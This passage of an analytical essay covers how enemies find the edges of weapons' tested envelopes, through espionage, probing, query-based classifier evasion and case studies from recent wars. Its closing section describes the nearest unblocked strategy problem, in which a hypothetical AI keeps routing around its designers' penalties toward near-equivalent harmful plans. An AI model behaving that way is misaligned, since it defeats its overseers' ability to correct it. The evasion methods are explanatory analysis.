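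Adolf Tolkachev, a radar designer at a Moscow research institute, volunteered to spy for the CIA and gave it a great deal of test data. *Tolkachev, A Worthy Successor to Penkovsky* (Royden, 2003) tells his story from the agency's own files. His first secret letters included the results of performance tests on new Soviet aircraft radars. On New Year's Day 1979 he gave a CIA officer 91 pages of notes, with formulas, diagrams and exact specifications. By April 1980 the agency also had his data on tests of how well Soviet fighter radars resisted jamming, which it had wanted for years and could not get from its technical collection systems.

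The results of a jamming trial come close to defining a radar's tested envelope, because they show which kinds of jamming it withstood and at what strength. An opponent who obtains them can design a jammer that falls outside that envelope without flying missions to probe the radar.

The Americans acted on what Tolkachev gave them. According to a December 1979 Defense Department memorandum, the Air Force completely reversed direction on a multimillion-dollar electronics package for one of its latest fighters. Military officials at a seminar in May 1979 said the material had saved them up to five years of research and development. Some of the documents described weapons that were not yet fully operational. TheJournal.ie, an Irish news site, reports that Tolkachev also revealed that Soviet fighters had "look-down, shoot-down" radars, which can detect targets flying below the aircraft, and that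 the United States could design its fighters and nuclear-capable cruise missiles accordingly. Flying a missile low to avoid detection depends on an assumption about the enemy's radar, and the leak corrected that assumption.

Royden was a retired CIA officer writing in the CIA's own journal, and most of the praise he quotes comes from officials who received the material. Those officials also noted that it agreed with the photographs and intercepted communications they already had, so part of its value was that it confirmed existing intelligence. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought the air war that would have tested the rest of its value.

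Royden also describes how hard it was for the institute to protect papers that its staff needed every day. In December 1979 it began requiring staff to leave their building passes at the library when they borrowed secret documents, which stopped Tolkachev from taking documents home at lunchtime to photograph. The institute dropped the rule two months later, after the women who made up most of its staff complained that they could no longer go out shopping at lunch. In June 1980 Tolkachev handed over almost 200 rolls of film, the most he ever delivered at one meeting.

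Tolkachev repeatedly asked the CIA for a poison pill, partly so that the KGB could not find out how much he had passed on. A weapon's owner who knows that a spy copied papers, but not which ones, cannot tell which limits the enemy has learned. The KGB arrested Tolkachev in 1985, and the Soviet Union executed him the following year. An American task force kept using his material until about 1990.

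### Captured weapons, debris and signals

An enemy who captures a weapon can learn things its makers never wrote down. For example, they can fire a gun in a cold chamber and find out how temperature affects it, which the makers' file doesn't cover.

In 1976 Viktor Belenko, a Soviet pilot, flew his MiG-25 fighter to Japan, an ally of the United States. Engineers with an intact fighter can run its radar on a test bench, measure the range at which it detects a target and try one kind of jamming after another, with no pilot at risk. The Soviet Union would have had to assume that the United States could learn all of this. Tolkachev told the CIA he had heard on Voice of America, the US government's broadcaster, that American specialists put the cost of re-equipping the MiG-25 after the defection at $3 billion. That figure is third-hand, and he quoted it while asking for more money. He had already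 given the CIA information about the new equipment, which was meant to replace what the defection had exposed.

Debris reveals less, but an enemy can often collect it after every engagement. If one of the gun's shells fails to explode, he can weigh the charge, set off a copy beside a drone and find that the burst destroys anything within 5 metres. He can time the shell's half-second flight by watching the gun fire. From those two figures he can work out the 40 m/s² limit without seeing any documents.

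Trials give off signals too, and rivals have intercepted them since the early Cold War. One now-declassified issue of the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence* contains an article on measuring radar parameters precisely and another on intercepting signals that leaked from a missile test. The American intelligence effort against the Soviet missile programme began even earlier. *Starting to Crack a Hard Target* (David, 2020) reconstructs it up to 1957 from declassified CIA papers and other sources, although most of the record remains secret.

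### Finding a way past a filter

An enemy can find the edge of the envelope by probing, without any leaked information. The mathematics of probing comes from research on spam. A spammer can open an account with an email provider, send himself messages and see which ones the filter stops. The research deals with how many messages he has to send before he finds one that serves his purpose and gets through.

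Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, gave the question an exact form. The attacker has an ideal message $x^*$, the one that would sell the most, and every departure from it costs him something:

$$a(x) = \sum_i a_i\,|x_i - x_i^*|$$

Here $x_i$ is the value of the message's $i$-th feature, such as how often it contains a certain word, and $a_i$ is the cost of changing that feature by one unit. The attacker begins with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes. In each query, he submits any message he likes and sees whether the filter blocks it. He wants the lowest-cost message that passes, or one whose cost is within a fixed factor of the lowest. The attack counts as efficient if the number of queries grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem, which depends mainly on the number of features.

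Lowd and Meek proved that an efficient attack exists against any linear filter with continuous features. Such a filter multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. The attacker starts from a blocked message and changes its features one at a time to match a message that passes, until the filter lets it through. He then finds the exact value of the last changed feature at which the filter's decision switches. From that point on the boundary, he varies each of the other features in turn to learn their relative weights. He picks the feature that lowers the total most per dollar and changes only that one.

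An invented air-defence filter shows why changing one feature is enough. Suppose it fires at any object for which 0.1 times the speed in metres per second, plus 20 times the radar size in square metres, exceeds 30. A drone that flies at 200 m/s with a radar size of 1 m² scores 40, so its builder has to cut the score by 10. Slowing the drone by 100 m/s would do this, and at $100 for each metre per second it would cost $10,000. Reducing the radar size by 0.5 m² would also do it, but at $50,000 per square metre it would cost $25,000. Any mixture of the two costs more than only slowing the drone.

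Other filters are harder to probe. If every feature is either present or absent, working out whether a particular feature matters is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. If all changes are equally undesirable to the attacker, he can still find a message that gets through with at most twice the minimum number of changes. Some filters prevent even that, such as one Lowd and Meek describe that passes only two messages, one much better for the attacker than the other. An attacker who starts with the worse one can find the better one only by luck or by trying an exponential number of possibilities.

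### Curved boundaries

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the result to filters with curved boundaries. Either the blocked messages or the passed messages must form a convex set, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the set stays inside it. The filter must not change during the attack and must always give the same answer to the same message. The attacker must know the features, be able to submit any combination of them, and have one blocked message and one passed message to start from.

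The invented interceptor roughly fits this description. It hits a missile with acceleration $a$ that begins to turn $t$ seconds before impact whenever

$$a \le 80\left(1 - \frac{0.4}{t}\right)^2$$

If we plot $a$ against $t$, the missiles that the weapon hits lie under this curve, and they form a convex set as long as the turn begins more than 0.6 seconds out.

When the blocked set is convex and costs add up across features, as in Lowd and Meek's formula, at least one of the cheapest ways out changes only a single feature. With $D$ features, the attacker has only $2D$ directions to search, up and down in each. Nelson and colleagues' basic method needs at most $2D \times L$ queries, where $L$ is the number of halvings needed to estimate the minimum cost as precisely as he wants. If he starts with an estimate within a factor of 16 and wants to be within 10%, $L$ is 5.

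The result depends heavily on how costs combine. If the attacker's cost is the straight-line distance from his ideal message (the $\ell_2$ norm again), small changes to many features at once may be cheaper than a large change to one, and he has to search all the mixtures. For that case Nelson and colleagues proved that every method needs at least

$$\left(\frac{(1+\epsilon)^2}{(1+\epsilon)^2-1}\right)^{\frac{D-2}{2}}$$

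queries against the worst convex set, where $\epsilon$ is the precision. The table uses a precision of 10% in both columns.

| Features the attacker can vary | Queries when costs add up (at most) | Queries when cost is straight-line distance (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 3 |
| 5 | 50 | 14 |
| 20 | 200 | 7 million |

A missile designer's costs are closer to the easier case, because he pays separately for airframes, engines and software, and his total cost is their sum. He also has few features to vary against a weapon like the interceptor, so even the exponential bound would not protect it. An image-recognition system with thousands of inputs is better protected.

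If the passed messages are the convex set, the attacker can search efficiently under either kind of cost, but only in the sense that the number of queries grows as $D^5$. For 20 features that is 3.2 million queries, before constants and logarithms, and no army could fire that many shots. Neither of these results covers a small gap in the middle of an otherwise sound envelope, such as a single altitude at which a radar loses its target. The targets that the radar tracks then don't form a convex set, and neither do the targets it misses if it also loses those beyond its maximum range. Finding such a gap by probing can take a very large number of attempts, so a leaked document that mentions it would be very useful to an attacker.

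### Probing the interceptor

Take the interceptor again, but from the side of an enemy who knows nothing about its lag or its acceleration. He has the airframe that turns at 50 m/s². He suspects that a late turn will get it past the interceptor, and he wants to know how late. He believes that the answer lies between 0.5 and 4.5 seconds before impact and wants it to within 0.25 seconds. If every firing gives a clean answer, he can halve the interval each time, and Nelson and colleagues give the number of steps as

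$$\left\lceil \log_2 \frac{4.5-0.5}{0.25} \right\rceil = \log_2 16 = 4$$

| Firing | Turn begins before impact | Result | Boundary now lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 s | hit | 0.5 and 2.5 s |
| 2 | 1.5 s | escapes by 7.9 m | 1.5 and 2.5 s |
| 3 | 2 s | hit | 1.5 and 2 s |
| 4 | 1.75 s | escapes by 3.7 m | 1.75 and 2 s |

The true boundary is about 1.91 seconds, so four missiles have told him what he wanted to know.

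Combat results are usually less clear-cut. Suppose the interceptor misses 10% of the missiles inside its envelope, because fuzes fail and radars lose their targets, and 50% of those outside it. The enemy then learns little from one firing, so he has to fire a batch at each turning time and count how many missiles get through. If he fires 15 per batch and treats a turning time as outside the envelope when at least 4 get through, he will misclassify an inside time about 5.6% of the time and an outside time about 1.8% of the time. A search of four batches uses 60 missiles and ends in the right interval about 86% of the time. At $500,000 per missile, it costs him $30 million, as much as the stronger airframes would have cost him for 1,000 missiles.

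The enemy gives up slightly less than that, because the probes are also attacks, and on these figures about 18 of the 60 get through. He can also stop a batch early. Each missile that gets through multiplies the odds in favour of "outside" by 5, so if he starts at even odds and the first three all get through, the odds are 125 to 1. Stopping as soon as the answer is clear would cut the average total to between 30 and 40 missiles.

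### One point beyond the edge

After the second firing in the table, the enemy knows a turning time that works. The last two firings locate the boundary more exactly, but this doesn't help him, because a missile that turns just past the boundary escapes by less than one that turns at 1.5 seconds. He needs only one point comfortably outside the envelope. In the noisy case, a single batch of 15 missiles that turn 1 second before impact might be enough.

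In the extreme case Lowd and Meek describe, an attacker who finds every passing message equally good needs no queries, because he can use the one he started with. The interceptor's enemy is nearly in that position, because a turn at 1 second is no harder for him than a turn at 1.9 seconds. Nelson and colleagues note that reconstructing the whole boundary of a convex set can take exponentially many queries, but their attacker looks for only one easy way through and leaves most of the boundary unexplored. Keeping the exact edge of the envelope secret therefore protects less than it seems to, because the enemy does not need to know it.

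### What war changes

A spammer pays almost nothing for a query and can always see the result in his test account. Lowd and Meek call free querying an idealisation. Nelson and colleagues add that real queries may be noisy or only partly observable, that the attacker may not know all the features, and that he must submit real objects rather than arbitrary points. All of these obstacles are worse in war. An enemy may not know whether the interceptor destroyed his missile or the missile broke up on its own. He can also test only the variations he thinks of.

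The defender also sees every probe. Nelson and colleagues note in a footnote that an attacker who searches outward from the attack he wants gives away his intentions. If fifteen missiles all turned 2.5 seconds before impact and the next fifteen all turned at 1.5, the interceptor's crew would know what the enemy was looking for. The crew's engineers also know the interceptor far better than he does, and they may change it between batches, in which case his earlier results no longer apply. Nelson and colleagues left open whether an attacker can search efficiently against a filter that adapts as he queries it.

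The enemy can find the edge of the envelope faster by using more missiles. If he tests several turning times at once, he needs fewer rounds of testing, and the defender has fewer chances to react between them. The table keeps the batches at 15 and the precision the same.

| Turning times tested in each round | Rounds | Missiles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 60 |
| 3 | 2 | 90 |
| 15 | 1 | 225 |

The defender might randomise the weapon's behaviour instead of changing the weapon, so that the same attack succeeds on one day and fails on another. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) reports a study of classifiers randomised to defend against attackers who reverse-engineer them. The best policy tended to be either to randomise uniformly, ignoring ordinary accuracy, or not to randomise at all. An interceptor that randomised uniformly would hit fewer ordinary missiles.

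### Watching more than hits and misses

These counts assume that a firing gives the enemy one yes-or-no answer. If his radar can track the interceptor in flight, he can measure the lag from a single firing, because he sees the interceptor begin to respond 0.4 seconds after his missile begins to turn.

The interceptor's maximum acceleration is harder to observe because the interceptor may not use all of it. It needs only about 62 m/s² against a turn that begins 4 seconds out, and 78 m/s² against one that begins at 2 seconds. Each interception therefore gives the enemy a lower bound on the maximum, and this bound rises towards the true value of 80 m/s² as his missiles approach the edge of the envelope. All these missiles are inside the envelope and are intercepted as guaranteed, but the enemy still learns from them where the guarantee ends.

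An enemy can also learn about an autonomous weapon from when it does not fire. If the gun never fires at drones that pass in front of the base's fuel store but hits drones on either side, an observer can infer that its makers forbade it to fire in that direction. Robotics researchers use the same reasoning, called constraint inference, to recover the rules that a person or machine is following. When a system repeatedly passes up an easier or more effective action, the most likely explanation is a rule against that action. One failure to fire might be a fault or a coincidence, so the inference takes repeated observations, but an enemy can make many of them with cheap drones.

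### Simulation and allies

An enemy who has estimates of the interceptor's lag and acceleration can replace most of his firings with calculation. For example, if he has watched a few interceptions and studied some debris, he might know only that the lag is between 0.3 and 0.5 seconds and the acceleration between 70 and 90 m/s². Those ranges put the boundary anywhere from 1.2 to 3.2 seconds before impact, so he can't locate it precisely. But a missile that turns 1 second before impact escapes for every combination in the ranges, by about 3 to 16 metres. He needs at most one batch of live firings to check that the calculation has left nothing important out.

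Software that recognises targets is easier still to study in this way if its developers started from a public model. Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, point out that an opponent can download such a model and search offline for inputs it gets wrong. Developers usually adapt a public model to a new task by retraining a small part of it, so the weapon would probably keep the original's weaknesses. Models trained in secret on the developer's own data may be much safer, but they cost more. Feldman and colleagues based their argument on what was known about image classifiers and did not test it on a weapon. If they are right, the opponent can make millions of queries at almost no expense and without the weapon's owner seeing them, as Lowd and Meek assumed.

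Simulation and leaks also shorten the remaining search. If a model or a stolen file places the boundary within a half-second interval, the enemy needs to halve the interval once instead of four times, which takes 15 missiles instead of 60.

Allies can divide the firings among themselves. If three countries face the same interceptor and pool their results, each needs to fire 20 missiles, and a fourth that joins later needs to fire none. Export sales help them too, because many buyers will use the weapon against many enemies, who can share what they learn from each engagement. Pooling works only if the weapon behaves the same everywhere. Results from a battery with last year's software, or from a crew that fires at a different range, may mislead an ally.

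## What recent wars show

In the invented example, the enemy saw the result of every probe and the interceptor stayed the same. Real wars are messier, and neither side publishes full figures. Still, in several cases a defence did worse after an attacker changed his methods. Each account below covers what the defence was built to handle, what the enemy changed, how he could have known the change would work, how large the effect was and what else might have caused it. All the weapons involved have tested envelopes, but outsiders can only infer the edges from results.

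### An assumption about numbers

Suppose a battery holds 20 of the invented interceptors and takes an hour to reload. Each interceptor's guarantee covers one incoming missile, so the battery's guarantee also assumes that no more than 20 missiles arrive within the hour. If 30 arrive, at least 10 get through, even if every missile flies exactly as the interceptor's makers expected. Armed forces call this saturation. The enemy has to pay for every missile beyond the limit, but he needs only a rough count of the launchers and no knowledge of how the interceptor flies.

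Iran got more missiles through Israel's defences in October 2024 than in April, after changing how it attacked. Israel, with American and other help, had built those defences in layers so that one system could catch what another missed. In April, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Shallow Ramparts*, Iran sent about 120 ballistic missiles, 30 cruise missiles and 170 drones, and only about nine ballistic missiles hit. In October it left out the slow drones and cruise missiles, which had given Israel more warning. It fired about 200 ballistic missiles, timed the launches so that Israeli crews could not reload between them, and aimed most of the missiles at one airbase, Nevatim. The institute counts 44 or 45 impacts across Israel, including 32 at Nevatim, where four missiles had hit in April.

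Iran probably learned this from the April attack itself. The institute attributes the October plan to the poor April result, and Iran could have made that plan without leaked information.

Israel's own choices explain some of the October hits. Cicurel (2025) reports in *Shielded by Fire* that Israel evacuated several bases, used its Arrow interceptors to protect key assets such as radars, and let some missiles land elsewhere. The missiles that reached Nevatim destroyed a few hangars but no aircraft. Officials told Cicurel that about 100 missiles struck Israeli bases, more than twice the institute's figure for the whole country, so every percentage for attacks like these depends on whose count is used.

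### Twelve days in June 2025

Israel and Iran fought a longer war from 13 to 24 June 2025. Israel's defences had grown since October. The United States had sent two batteries of THAAD, which intercepts ballistic missiles at high altitude, and several destroyers with their own interceptors. The Arrow system combined data from all of them and recommended which unit should fire at which missile.

Iran began with large overnight barrages, as in 2024. According to Cicurel, it changed its approach within a few days. From 18 June it fired smaller waves more often, including in the morning and daytime. It turned to heavier, longer-range and more accurate missiles, some with cluster warheads. It also shifted its aim from military bases to infrastructure and cities, and again attacked places it had already hit, such as Be'er Sheva in the south.

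Firing again at a city where an earlier missile got through is a simple form of probing. Faucon and Smith (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Through Trial and Error, Iran Found Gaps in Israel's Storied Air Defenses* that 8% of Iran's missiles got past the defences in the first half of the war and 16% in the second. On 22 June, Iran's most successful day, 10 of 27 missiles hit Israel. The figures come from JINSA, the Washington institute where Cicurel works, which campaigns for closer US-Israeli defence cooperation.

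JINSA's totals for the war allow more than one explanation for the doubling, though it looks like an enemy finding the edge of an envelope. Iran fired 574 missiles, of which 532 threatened Israeli territory. The defenders tried to intercept 322 of these and stopped 273, or 85%. The other 49 hit populated areas, infrastructure or bases. The 210 or so that the defenders didn't try to intercept either failed in flight or fell on open ground, where Israel had no reason to intercept them.

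The 49 hits are 9% of the missiles that threatened Israel but 15% of those it tried to stop. The figures of 8% and 16% evidently use the wider count, which treats a missile that lands in a field as one that did not get through. If interceptors stop 85% of the missiles they engage throughout the war, 8% of all incoming missiles get through when Israel engages about half of them, and 15% get through when it engages them all. Cicurel says that once Iran aimed at cities, Israel had to intercept a far greater proportion. The change of target could therefore explain most of the rise from 8% to 16% even if no interceptor performed worse.

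The numbers are also so small that a single day can change the trend. If Iran fired fewer than about 100 missiles in the second half of the war, the 10 hits on 22 June account for the whole increase in the hit rate. If it fired 150, the hit rate on the other days would still have been about 11%.

At the same time, Israeli strikes also cut Iran's launchers from nearly 500 to roughly 100, so Iran could no longer fire large barrages and had to use longer-range missiles from farther east. US officials indicated that Israel was running low on interceptors by the end of the war and saving them. Some of the solid-fuelled missiles that Iran may have used can also manoeuvre, which makes their paths harder to predict.

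The Foreign Policy Research Institute treats the smaller waves as a weakness, because the defences could handle them more easily than the single large attack of October 2024. Cicurel found that smaller waves got more missiles through than the big barrages earlier in the same war. Both can be right, since they compare June's waves with different attacks. There is fairly good evidence that Iran learned where and when to aim, but much weaker evidence that it learned anything about the interceptors' limits.

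### Patriot and the missiles that dive

Ukraine, whose main defence against ballistic missiles is the American Patriot system, has a clearer case of a changed flight path. *Ukraine's Air Force explains why Patriot systems have become less effective against Russian missiles* (Tyshchenko, 2025) summarises a broadcast in which Yurii Ihnat, a spokesman for the Ukrainian Air Force, explained the difficulty. Against ballistic missiles, Patriot works automatically and has to calculate the point where the interceptor will meet the target. A missile that weaves as it approaches makes that point harder to predict.

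*What Happened to Ukraine's Ballistic Missile Defense?*, a post in the specialist newsletter Missile Matters, points out that the makers of Patriot's interceptors designed them with manoeuvring targets in mind. It notes that the American ATACMS missile could manoeuvre in its final phase some 15 years before Russia's equivalent entered service. Patriot's tested envelope therefore includes some manoeuvres, though its exact limits are secret.

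On 2 October 2025 the Financial Times reported that Russia had modified two missiles, the ground-launched Iskander-M and the air-launched Kinzhal, to follow an ordinary path for most of the flight, then dive steeply or swerve near the target. According to Missile Matters, Russia could make this change through the onboard computer and the mission-planning software, with no new hardware. The steeper dive raises the missile's vertical speed, which leaves the interceptor less time to react, but it reduces the missile's ability to swerve sideways. The modified missiles resemble the invented missile that turned one second before impact. Russia may have found a rule about when a target manoeuvres that it could break with little effort.

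Ihnat also said that one radar cannot detect all the missiles when they come from several directions, so a city needs several systems. In May 2025 he had said that the modified missiles carried radar decoys, according to TWZ's *Ukraine's Patriots Now Struggling To Intercept Enhanced Russian Ballistic Missiles*.

Nobody has published a Russian account of how the designers chose the new paths. According to Missile Matters, they probably compared dives and repeated the ones that got through, just as Western manufacturers study each engagement to improve their interceptors. TWZ, a military news site, notes that constant use of Patriot gives an adversary repeated chances to study it. Ukrainian and Western officials have not said that Russia had a stolen document.

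The US Defense Intelligence Agency found that Ukraine had "struggled to consistently use Patriot" because Russian missiles now changed trajectory. The finding appears in an account of April to June 2025 by the Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve (2025), who reports to Congress on American aid to Ukraine.

| Date (2025) | Missiles stopped | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| 28 June | 1 of 7 ballistic missiles | Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve |
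| 9 July | 7 of 13 missiles, types not given | Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve |
| August | 37% of ballistic missiles | Financial Times |
| September | 6% of ballistic missiles | Financial Times |
| 1 October | 0 of 4 Iskander-Ms | Ukrainian Air Force |

Most later accounts repeat the fall from 37% to 6%, which has a single origin. The Moscow Times' *Russia Upgrades Missiles to Evade Ukraine's Patriot Defenses* (2025) explains that the Financial Times analysed Ukrainian Air Force data compiled by the Center for Information Resilience in London. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation that keeps a monthly count, puts the August rate at 44%. Its September count found that interception rates for missiles had changed little overall, although it also cited the Financial Times on the drop against ballistic missiles.

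The numbers behind these percentages are small. The foundation counted 156 missiles in August, about a third of them ballistic. Russia fired fewer ballistic missiles in September, so if the August count is right, the 6% that Ukraine shot down amounted to about three at most.

The percentages also include missiles that no Patriot could have reached. OSW, a think tank in Warsaw, objected within days that Russia aims many Iskanders and Kinzhals at places without Patriot cover. *Iskander*, an analysis from the British defence institute RUSI, makes the same point with more data. In 273 of the 345 attacks that included these missiles, Ukraine intercepted none of them, but it had only six Patriot batteries for the whole country.

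Missile Matters gives a range for Patriot's performance before the drop, and a success rate of 60% against missiles aimed at places it covers is near the bottom of that range. At that rate, an overall rate of 37% means Russia aimed about 62% of its missiles at covered places. For a change in targets alone to lower the overall rate to 6%, Russia would have had to cut that share to 10%. If its targets stayed the same, Patriot's success rate at covered places would have had to fall from 60% to about 10%. Both changes are large, and the drop probably came from a mixture of the two. Missile Matters says Russia had been firing more ballistic missiles at the front line, which Patriot seldom protects. But officials told the Financial Times that missiles had hit at least four drone factories in and around Kyiv that summer.

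Interceptor shortages matter too. If each interceptor has an independent 65% chance of success, firing two stops 88% of missiles and firing three stops 96%. Ukraine once fired two or three at each missile and now probably fires one. Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia modified its missiles to evade Ukrainian air defence* (2025) quotes the Financial Times on slower American deliveries in the same period. But as Missile Matters notes, the shortage already existed in August, when the interception rate was higher, so it can't easily explain a sudden fall.

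The dates are a similar problem for the flight-path explanation. Ihnat described the weaving missiles in May, and the Defense Intelligence Agency's finding covers the spring, but the interception rate then rose over the summer. The new trajectories can explain the fall in September only if Russia changed them again, perhaps by making the dive steeper, or used them much more often. Ukraine's defence attaché in Washington, Borys Kremenetskyi, did tell Janes, a defence news service, on 7 November that intercepts had decreased because of the trajectory upgrades, and that Patriot's makers were working on a response. He is well placed to know, but he also has an interest in getting the Patriot upgrade.

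Reports from 2026 put more weight on the interceptor shortage. The Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve (2026) says that Ukraine stopped about 88% of some 19,000 drones and missiles between January and March, up from 81% in the previous quarter. Drones made up nearly all of that total, so the figure barely reflects how Ukraine fared against ballistic missiles. According to the Inspector General's next quarterly report (2026), Ukraine kept intercepting drones and cruise missiles at high rates but was significantly short of munitions to counter ballistic missiles. On 2 July President Zelenskyy acknowledged that Ukraine lacked Patriot interceptors.

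Russia fired 126 ballistic missiles in July, the most in any month of the year, according to a New York Times count cited by EUISS, the European Union's security research institute. Lockheed Martin made 600 interceptors for all its customers in 2025. At two interceptors per missile, a year of attacks at July's rate would use about 3,000. A battery with no interceptors cannot stop a missile on any path, so low interception rates in 2026 would not show whether the steep dive still works.

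### Spent interceptors and lost radars

Early in 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and Iran struck US bases in Jordan and the Gulf. An Iranian missile that reached its target there may have got through because Iran had learned something about the defences, or because the defending battery was short of interceptors or had lost its radar.

The Americans had defended such a base once before, on 23 June 2025, when Iran fired 14 missiles at Al Udeid in Qatar and Patriot crews used about 30 interceptors to stop 13 of them. Iran had signalled the attack in advance. Cicurel warned afterwards that Gulf bases are closer to Iran than Israel is and have less time to respond. General Frank McKenzie, a former head of US forces in the region, had judged that the bases would not remain viable in a long war.

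The supply of interceptors was already low when the new war began in the first months of 2026. In the 12 days of June 2025, the United States fired over 150 THAAD interceptors, roughly a quarter of its stock, and about 80 ship-launched SM-3s. It was due to receive 12 THAAD interceptors that year and to acquire 37 more in 2026. Cicurel estimated that the factory could refill the THAAD stock in about a year and a half if it served no other customers, which would have taken until the end of 2026. Before crediting a hit on a base to Iranian adaptation, an analyst would have to know how many interceptors the base's crews fired at each missile and how many they would have fired with a full stock.

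The interceptor gets the target's position from the radar, so an enemy who destroys the radar doesn't need a better missile. Destroying it breaks the assumption that every part of the system is intact, which is so basic that a specification may not mention it.

Iran had suffered this itself. Its air defences relied on four Russian S-300 batteries and several systems of its own, some of which it said could threaten stealth aircraft. In April 2024 Israel struck the radar of the S-300 battery near Isfahan. In October it attacked more of the S-300 sites and two early-warning radars near the Iraqi border, and in June 2025 it hit further early-warning radars in the opening strikes. Israel claimed full control of the air within days. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, Iran could show only one Israeli drone it had destroyed and an American cruise missile that had probably crashed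 by itself.

Part of Iran's weakness was visible beforehand in published footage of a command post near the Natanz nuclear site. Analysts at the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research centre, saw from the radar displays that the early-warning radars and the missile batteries did not share one picture. Crews had to hand each target from one system to the other, and a fast attack could exploit the delay. The footage was a leak in the sense used here, although nobody stole anything. Israel may not have learned of the delay this way, since its intelligence services had spent more than a year preparing the campaign and probably had better sources. The S-300 losses may also have mattered more than the delay.

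### The SA-6 in 1973

In October 1973 a defensive weapon surprised the attacking Israeli air force. Israeli aircraft carried jammers that worked against the radars of the Soviet SA-2 and SA-3 missiles, which Egypt had used in earlier fighting. The tested envelope in this case was the jammer's, and it held as long as hostile radars transmitted in the bands it covered.

Egypt and Syria had since acquired the SA-6, a mobile missile that homes in on the reflection of a continuous radar beam. The beam used a band outside the jammers' coverage, and many Israeli pilots got no warning that a missile was tracking them. On 9 October, the fourth day of the war, Israeli officials told the US secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, that they had lost 49 aircraft. Histories usually put the total for the war at about 100.

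Engineers had built Israel's jammers to counter radars whose signals were already on record, so the jammers would not have worked against any radar in a new band. The SA-6 had not been used in a war before 1973, and its opponents had had little chance to study its signals. Its designers may have known nothing about the jammers. An enemy can end up outside a weapon's verified envelope by building something new, without looking for the envelope's edge.

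The SA-6 did not cause all of the losses. Pilots who flew low to avoid it came within range of radar-guided guns and shoulder-fired missiles. Israel's army was also in such trouble in the first days that the air force sent aircraft to support it before suppressing the missile batteries. The loss of 49 aircraft reflects the whole Arab air defence, including the SA-6's effect on where pilots flew.

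### Excalibur under jamming

The American Excalibur artillery shell steers by GPS, so its accuracy depends on receiving satellite signals during flight. Motion sensors keep it on course for a while if the signals drop out, but their error grows with time. Russia used jamming against the shell in Ukraine.

Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told a House subcommittee in March 2024 that Excalibur hit its targets about 70% of the time when Ukraine first used it, but only 6% of the time six weeks later. That May the Washington Post, citing confidential Ukrainian assessments, reported that the hit rate had fallen below 10% over several months and that Ukraine had stopped using the shell in 2023. The two accounts describe a similar drop in accuracy but suggest that it happened at different speeds.

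Russia didn't need a leak or much probing to find this limit. The makers advertised the shell as GPS-guided, and armies had known for decades that jammers can drown out weak satellite signals. Russia still had to find out how much jamming it needed and where to place the jammers, but its troops could learn that by watching where the shells landed.

Jamming probably explains most of the drop, because other GPS-guided weapons in Ukraine also lost accuracy. The exact figures are less certain, since jamming varied along the front and 6% may describe a bad sector or a bad month. Crews may also have been firing at harder targets by then. Both accounts appear to rest on information from the Ukrainian side, which wanted better weapons from its suppliers.

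### What the cases cannot show

None of these weapons is known to have a formal proof of its behaviour in combat, so the cases concern only tested envelopes. In them, enemies found conditions in which a weapon did worse than its trials or earlier record suggested. None shows an enemy reading an autonomous weapon's proved limit and attacking just outside it, as attackers did with certified image classifiers. Patriot, which runs automatically against ballistic missiles, comes closest to being autonomous.

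The cases are also poor evidence about secrecy. Excalibur's dependence on GPS was public, and Iran could see from its own attacks how many missiles got through. Russia may have worked out the steep dive from the results of its attacks alone, but if it had a stolen manual, neither side would be likely to announce it.

Published cases are also a biased sample, because the public hears mostly about the changes that worked. When an enemy builds a faster missile or tries a new flight path and the defence copes, the enemy has no reason to report the failure, and the defender may prefer not to reveal how much margin it had. The public therefore cannot tell how many failed attempts came before the successful ones, and that number would show how well the envelope was hidden.

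Armed forces guard the most useful missing information most closely: how many interceptors crews fired at each missile, what path the missile flew, and which missiles crews chose not to intercept. The defender has all of this. The attacker knows the paths and can observe some of the rest, so an outsider judging whether the attacker found the edge of the envelope often has less evidence than the attacker had.

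## Comparison with the nearest unblocked strategy problem in AI

An owner who learns how an enemy got past his weapon can change it so that the same attack fails. The enemy then looks for another attack, and the easiest one to find is often a small variation on the last. AI safety researchers call a similar pattern the nearest unblocked strategy problem, but in their version there is no enemy, and an AI system gets around restrictions set by its own designers.

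Eliezer Yudkowsky described the problem in the Arbital entry *Nearest unblocked strategy*. An AI chooses option $X$ because $X$ scores highest on its goal. The programmers dislike $X$, so they add a penalty $P$ that they think covers $X$ and all similar options. If $P$ misses some of them, the AI's new best option may be $X'$, the option most similar to $X$ that doesn't trigger the penalty.

His example is an AI with the goal of making people happy. At first it organises files and tells jokes. When the programmers give it more computing power, it gains the option of giving people heroin, which scores better than jokes. They deduct 100 points for heroin, and the AI switches to cocaine. They penalise the drugs on the official list, and it plans to invent a new one. When they penalise giving people any mind-altering drug by force, it plans to build a separate machine to do it, then to pay humans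 to do it, then to advertise voluntary use. The programmers penalise the advertising too, the AI goes back to small helpful jobs, and all seems well. Later it becomes too capable for them to edit, and its options include altering people's brains to produce their own opiates.

Suppose heroin scores 90, cocaine 85 and jokes 10. The penalty lowers heroin to −10, but the AI then moves to cocaine. It will return to jokes only when the programmers have penalised every unwanted plan that scores above 10. They can't count those plans in advance, because the AI keeps gaining the ability to consider more of them.

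Yudkowsky expects the problem to recur when three conditions hold. The AI must choose actions for their consequences, or search in some other way that can lead from a blocked option to a similar one with the same appeal. The space of options must be so rich that nobody can be sure of having described all the neighbours of $X$. And the programmers must lack a complete definition of what they want. Noughts and crosses doesn't meet the second condition, because programmers could forbid the centre square and check that no other square is almost the centre. Chess is too complicated for such a check, but a chess program has an exact definition of a win, so its programmers don't have to keep adding rules about which positions are good.

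### Two searches

The AI and the enemy of a weapon are solving these two problems:

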